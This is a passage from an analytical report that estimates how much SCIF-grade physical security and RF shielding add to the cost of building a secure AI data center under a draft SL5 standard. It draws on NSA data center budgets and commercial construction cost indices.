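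Federal building requirements also add costs. Both projects had to follow military design criteria and NSA's engineering standards, and to aim for at least a silver rating for environmental design. The government also charged 5.7 percent for supervision and inspection, which came to $44.8 million at Fort Meade and $79.6 million in Utah. A private AI developer building a SCIF would not necessarily face any of these requirements.

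Purchase prices are also a poor guide to construction costs. The National Security Agency plans to buy the San Antonio campus it now leases, which includes a data center, offices and a warehouse, for $447 million. That is $469 per square foot for about 953,000 square feet, less than the construction price of Building 4. But the price includes 100 acres of land, combines the data center with the warehouse, and may leave out improvements the government has already paid for as a tenant.

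### How large the premium could have been

The itemized budgets allow a better method, which doesn't require a commercial price. Dividing the total of the lines that might contain SCIF costs by the rest of the construction budget gives a premium ratio, which rises as more lines are included in that total.

| Costs attributed to the SCIF | Fort Meade | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Building enhancements and construction security | 11% | 10% |
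| The above, plus building and perimeter security | 17% | 14% |
| The above, plus all separately funded equipment | 24–35% | 30% |

The first row is the most plausible estimate, at $1.2 million per megawatt at Fort Meade and $1.9 million in Utah, in the prices of the time. It may overstate the premium, since some enhancements are for computing. The second row adds fences and barriers that many commercial data centers also have. The third is deliberately extreme, because it counts furniture, computers and, in Utah, utilities as if they were all SCIF costs. The range for Fort Meade exists because the two budget books give different equipment totals.

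These percentages are not strict upper limits, because other lines could include SCIF costs, such as power filters under "Electrical" and shielded air vents under "Mechanical." Filters are unlikely to change the result much, since even at ten times the rough price given earlier they would be about 5 percent of Fort Meade's electrical budget. The time electricians lose to searches and escorts could matter more, because the electrical line is so large. If security delays had raised the cost of all electrical and mechanical work by 10 percent, Fort Meade's premium in the first row would be about 16 percent instead of 11.

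The budgets rule out a premium as large as that of an office SCIF, which costs roughly twice as much as an ordinary office. If the SCIF rules had doubled the cost of Fort Meade's primary facilities, the same facilities would have cost $284 million without the rules, which is less than the $343 million spent on power and cooling alone. In Utah, an ordinary data center would have cost $570 million by the same calculation, while power and cooling cost $864 million. The rules could have doubled the cost only if a large part of the generators, chillers and wiring had been bought to satisfy them, and nothing in the rules or the budget forms suggests that.

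## Estimating the premium for a GPU hall

NSA's budgets suggest that SCIF work added roughly 10 to 17 percent to the cost of its two data centers. A private AI developer would follow different rules and pack much more power into each square foot, so the same percentage may not apply. The estimate here therefore uses a hypothetical 200,000-square-foot building with 100 megawatts of computing.

### What the SL5 draft requires of a building

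The developer would likely start with version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The standard's model attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

They put every system with a network path to the protected models or secrets inside a Red Zone. Within the Red Zones are Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines that work directly with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A Red Zone needs:

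- construction to "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, with an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows
- soundproofing to Sound Group 3 or 4
- RF shielding and dedicated power conditioning, with no wireless equipment
- a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance and exit
- an alarm system and outer layers of security, such as a fence

In a Weight Enclave, machines that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, the specification for metal rooms that provide 100 dB of shielding. Training and inference (running a finished model) both happen in the enclaves, so most of the GPUs in a hall could need these racks.

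The government would not accredit the building, so it would not be a SCIF even if its construction matched one. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, and company vetting replaces government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

Some of the rules are stricter than the ones they borrow from. Thiergart and colleagues set a five-minute alarm response for open storage, even though they also call for security in depth, for which ODNI's standard would allow 15 minutes.

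### What the draft leaves open

The "applicable subset" depends on whether the owner is worried only about theft of model weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and stolen research ideas. An owner worried only about weights and keys might argue that a hall where nobody discusses research needs no soundproofing.

Thiergart and colleagues list several open questions about buildings. One is the TEMPEST zone, a classification that determines how much protection the equipment needs. They cite a 1992 TEMPEST standard, but its title describes laboratory test requirements, so it is unlikely to specify how many decibels a wall must block.

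They also haven't decided whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or something less. The choice may have little effect on the budget. In *Quote for RF Shielded Enclosure*, a manufacturer tells a customer that switching from a double-walled 100 dB enclosure to a single-walled 80 dB one would save about $4,000. Across 1,000 racks, that would be $4 million, or 0.3 percent of the cost of a $1.3 billion data center.

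The premium depends heavily on whether a Weight Enclave must be isolated by rack, by room or by building, because that determines how much floor area the SCIF rules cover and how much metal the owner has to buy. It also depends on whether separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. If they can't, the owner might have to duplicate some of the most expensive equipment on the site, and none of the estimates below include that cost.

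### The search for a published price

Several other organizations published work on secure AI data centers in 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) comes closest in subject, with a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technologies, but the report's summary gives no construction cost.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its perimeter, and the systems that control power and cooling to a separate project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares existing standards with the needs of AI training, and its summary gives no construction cost either. It finds that current data center standards rarely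 recommend enough control of emanations outside classified settings, so an ordinary data center probably has no shielding whose cost could be deducted from the premium.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, says security features are cheaper to include from the start than to add later, but its summary doesn't say by how much. The SL5 team may produce better numbers. It is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with AI developers, according to MATS, a research training program. For now, anyone who wants a price has to add up the costs of individual components.

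### What a commercial AI data center costs

The construction consultancy Turner & Townsend bases its annual data center cost index on more than 500 current or recent projects in 62 markets. CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* gives the October 2026 results. Construction costs an average of $12.06 million per megawatt in North America and $15.01 million per megawatt in Silicon Valley.

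Data centers for AI cost more to build than others because they need liquid cooling. Turner & Townsend's *AI data center rush raises alarm over construction supply chain* put the difference at 7 to 10 percent in the United States in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, adds the same percentage to the index in its model of a one-gigawatt AI data center. Adding it here gives $12.9 million to $13.3 million per megawatt, although the 2026 index may already include some of the cost of liquid cooling.

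Other estimates vary more. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) covers the whole cost of building on a new site, including land but not chips. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports the guide's range as $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives an average of $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding builds.

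A baseline of $13 million per megawatt is reasonable. At that rate, the hypothetical building would cost $1.3 billion without servers, or $6,500 per square foot. That is about 22 times JLL's average for fitting out an office.

### Assumptions for the three layouts

The building is a single-story square, 20 feet high. It holds 1,000 racks that average 100 kilowatts each, which Loizeau treats as a realistic density for a site of this power. Each rack takes up 60 square feet, including aisles and nearby equipment, so the data halls cover 60,000 square feet. The halls are grouped in a single block. The other 140,000 square feet hold electrical rooms, cooling equipment, offices and a loading area.

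In the first layout, the whole building is a shielded SCIF. In the second, only the block of data halls is. The third puts an ordinary, unshielded SCIF wall around the halls and shields each rack instead.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF construction without shielding, per square foot of SCIF floor | $190 | $330 |
| Room shielding, per square foot of shielded surface | $30 | $240 |
| Shielded rack, each | $30,000 | $100,000 |
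| Power filters and coolant openings for 100 megawatts | $3.6 million | $36 million |
| Construction security | $0.3 million | $37 million |

The prices for SCIF construction come from applying the Army's factors for large SCIFs to the $471 military office price. Only the high price includes soundproofing. The SCIF addition at Fort Gordon supports the low price. It cost $78 per square foot more than an office at the time, or about $187 after adjusting for the rise in military office prices. NSA's Building 5 cost no more than about $290 per square foot above an office, which falls between the low and high prices.

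The shielding price is the least well-supported number in the table. The best evidence for a whole data center is an estimate in Interference Technology, a trade publication, by an expert named Caruso. He says that protection against electromagnetic pulses would add 5 to 8 percent to building costs at a new facility. If he means the cost of the whole facility, the protection would add $65 million to $104 million for the hypothetical building, or roughly $150 to $240 per square foot of shield.

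He might mean only the building, without the power and cooling equipment. Loizeau puts that at about 15 percent of the capital cost, close to the 17 percent that CRE Daily reports for the shell, core and site work. The shielding would then cost only $22 to $36 per square foot of shield, which seems too cheap for a metal room but believable for carefully installed foil. The Army's shielding factor works out to about $150, so the wider reading is probably closer for a metal enclosure.

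Prices for shielded racks are hardly any better documented. In 2020, one fabricator offered a custom aluminum cabinet, rated at 100 dB but smaller than a GPU rack, for about $29,000, with filters extra. An order for 1,000 identical racks should get a lower price per square foot of metal. But a rack that takes in 100 kilowatts and coolant is harder to build than a cabinet for laboratory computers, hence the high price of $100,000. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* describes a ready-made enclosure just under seven feet tall, marketed for data center equipment among other uses, but gives no price.

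The one listed price for power filters, discussed earlier, works out to $18,000 per megawatt if the filters run at half their rating, or $1.8 million for 100 megawatts. Doubling that to cover installation and the coolant openings gives $3.6 million. The high case is ten times as much, $36 million. If half of that went on coolant openings, the owner could spend almost $1,200 on each of the 15,400 half-inch tubes that 100 megawatts might need, which should be more than enough.

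The low estimate for construction security is the cost of following the ordinary domestic rules with one full-time site security manager for 78 weeks. The high estimate is the $0.15 million per megawatt that NSA budgeted for its data centers, adjusted for the same rise in military office prices.

### The results

The table gives the added cost of each layout. A fourth row combines shielded halls with shielded racks, because Thiergart and colleagues call for both.

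| Layout | Added cost | Per square foot of building | Per megawatt | Share of facility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole building shielded | $55–$244 million | $275–$1,218 | $0.55–$2.44 million | 4.2–18.7% |
| Only the data halls shielded | $19–$126 million | $97–$632 | $0.19–$1.26 million | 1.5–9.7% |
| Unshielded halls, shielded racks | $45–$193 million | $227–$964 | $0.45–$1.93 million | 3.5–14.8% |
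| Shielded halls and shielded racks | $53–$262 million | $265–$1,312 | $0.53–$2.62 million | 4.1–20.2% |

Shielding only the halls is the cheapest option because it leaves 70 percent of the floor outside the SCIF. The owner needs about 140,000 square feet of shield instead of 436,000. The larger shield seems useful only if the offices also handle model weights or research secrets. Even then, a small separate SCIF for the researchers would cost less.

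Whole-building shields exist. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility Project* (2025) says that the utility building mentioned earlier, which is less than half the size of this one, passed tests to the military's pulse-protection standard.

Shielding all 1,000 racks costs more than shielding the room around them. The racks have about 106,000 square feet of surface, not much less than the halls, and each needs its own door and openings. Shielding racks costs less than shielding the room only if fewer than about 140 racks need it at the low prices, or fewer than about 335 at the high prices. The low-price comparison is slightly biased against rack shielding, because it assumes foil for the room and much stronger shielding for the racks.

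Denser racks would help, since 100 megawatts would fit in 455 racks of 220 kilowatts each. An owner could also keep some machines out of the Weight Enclaves, because Thiergart and colleagues let AI models run research experiments elsewhere in the Red Zone.

If the final standard accepts isolation by room, the owner could drop the shielded racks and save $34 million to $136 million, moving from the fourth row of the table to the second. This is worth asking about before ordering any racks.

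None of these figures includes a contingency. CRE Daily reports that contingencies make up 16 percent of the cost of a new site, so adding them to the security work in the same proportion would raise every result by about a fifth.

### A check against Fort Meade

NSA's Fort Meade data center is a partly independent test. Its budget lines for building enhancements and construction security total $74.4 million, or about $179 million after the adjustment for military office prices. That is $3 million per megawatt, more than any of the results above.

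Fort Meade also has much more floor area per megawatt. The whole complex has 9,500 square feet per megawatt, compared with 2,000 in the invented building, and it has almost twice as much computer floor per megawatt. Scaling the cost by the area of the whole complex gives $63 million for the invented building, and scaling it by computer floor gives $153 million. Those are 4.8 and 11.8 percent of the facility cost, well inside the range for a fully shielded building. The agreement is encouraging, but the price adjustment is based on offices, so it is crude for a data center.

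### Floor area matters more than the price of shielding

The next table varies the floor area and the shielding price for a fully shielded building. Power stays at 100 megawatts, and everything else stays at the middle of its range.

| Floor area | Shielding at $30 | Shielding at $150 | Shielding at $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 square feet | $71 million (5.5%) | $98 million (7.6%) | $119 million (9.1%) |
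| 200,000 square feet | $104 million (8.0%) | $156 million (12.0%) | $195 million (15.0%) |
| 400,000 square feet | $168 million (12.9%) | $270 million (20.8%) | $347 million (26.7%) |

Starting from the middle of the table, doubling the floor area adds $114 million. Doubling the shielding price from $150 to $300 would add only $65 million. Floor area has the larger effect because it increases both the shield and the rest of the SCIF construction. (The percentages in the bottom row are a little too high, since a bigger building would also cost more without the security work.)

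An owner can therefore save more by drawing a smaller perimeter than by negotiating the price of metal. But some costs don't fall with floor area. With only the halls shielded and every price at its midpoint, the premium is about $75 million, and just over half of that is for power filters, coolant openings and construction security, which would cost the same if the halls were half the size.

The percentages also depend on the price of the ordinary data center. At $8.9 million per megawatt, the bottom of CRE Daily's range, the most expensive version of the fully shielded building has a premium of 27 percent. At $23.3 million per megawatt, the same walls and filters add 10 percent.

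Loizeau's study is about neoclouds, companies that rent out GPUs and build data centers for roughly half the usual cost per megawatt, partly by omitting duplicate power supplies and full backup generation. At half of $13 million per megawatt, the premium for shielding only the halls would be 3 to 19 percent instead of 1.5 to 9.7 percent. Because the percentage depends on the base construction cost, dollars per megawatt at a stated floor area are a safer figure to apply to other projects.

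### What office prices count twice and what they miss

Part of the cost of building a SCIF is for security equipment that a commercial data center already has, particularly if its owner follows the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026). *Data Center Security Principles* calls for several overlapping layers of security, designed in from the beginning.

If only the halls are secured, SCIF construction without shielding costs $11 million to $20 million. If half of that spending duplicated equipment already on the site, the true premium would be $6 million to $10 million lower, a difference of less than 1 percent of the facility cost.

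Adding the cost of guards would be a bigger mistake. The estimates use only the Army's construction factors. Its factors for security administration would add another $75 million to $85 million for a building of this size, much of it presumably for guards. A commercial data center already employs guards, and the $37 million in the high case should cover the additional people needed during construction.

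Office prices also leave out some of the costs of a GPU hall. For example, Adamo Security sells a prefabricated SCIF server room from $210,000, with five tons of cooling, enough to remove about 18 kilowatts of heat, and up to four 30-amp outlets for network equipment. A single 142-kilowatt GPU rack gives off eight times as much heat as that room can handle. A price per square foot based on such a room therefore includes almost nothing for filters or coolant pipes.

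Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* similarly finds that ICD 705 upgrades affect nearly every part of a factory-built data center. Armag has an interest in making the job sound difficult, but a builder who budgets only for thicker walls and better locks will underestimate the cost.

The separate allowance for filters and coolant openings is meant to cover this gap, but it could be far off because nobody has published a price for bringing 100 megawatts through a radio-frequency shield. If the true cost were twice the high figure, the premium for shielded halls would rise from 9.7 to 12.5 percent. The omission could therefore matter more than the double counting, at least for a shielded hall.

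### What the office ratio would give

Using an office's premium ratio would cause a much larger error than any of these uncertainties. At the roughly 100 percent premium of a moderate-sized office SCIF, securing the hypothetical data center would cost $1.3 billion, more than five times the highest estimate for a fully shielded building and about 67 times the lowest estimate for shielded halls. The Army's total factor for a large shielded SCIF, 2.30, would bring the total construction cost to $3 billion.

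The $1.3 billion comes to about $3,000 per square foot of wall, floor and roof in the whole-building shield, or 20 times the price implied by the Army's shielding factor.

Under the office ratio, the security premium would also rise with ordinary construction inflation. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reports that American data centers cost 13 percent more to build than a year earlier, as developers compete for electricity, skilled workers and materials. At that ratio, this increase alone would have added about $150 million to the cost of securing this building.
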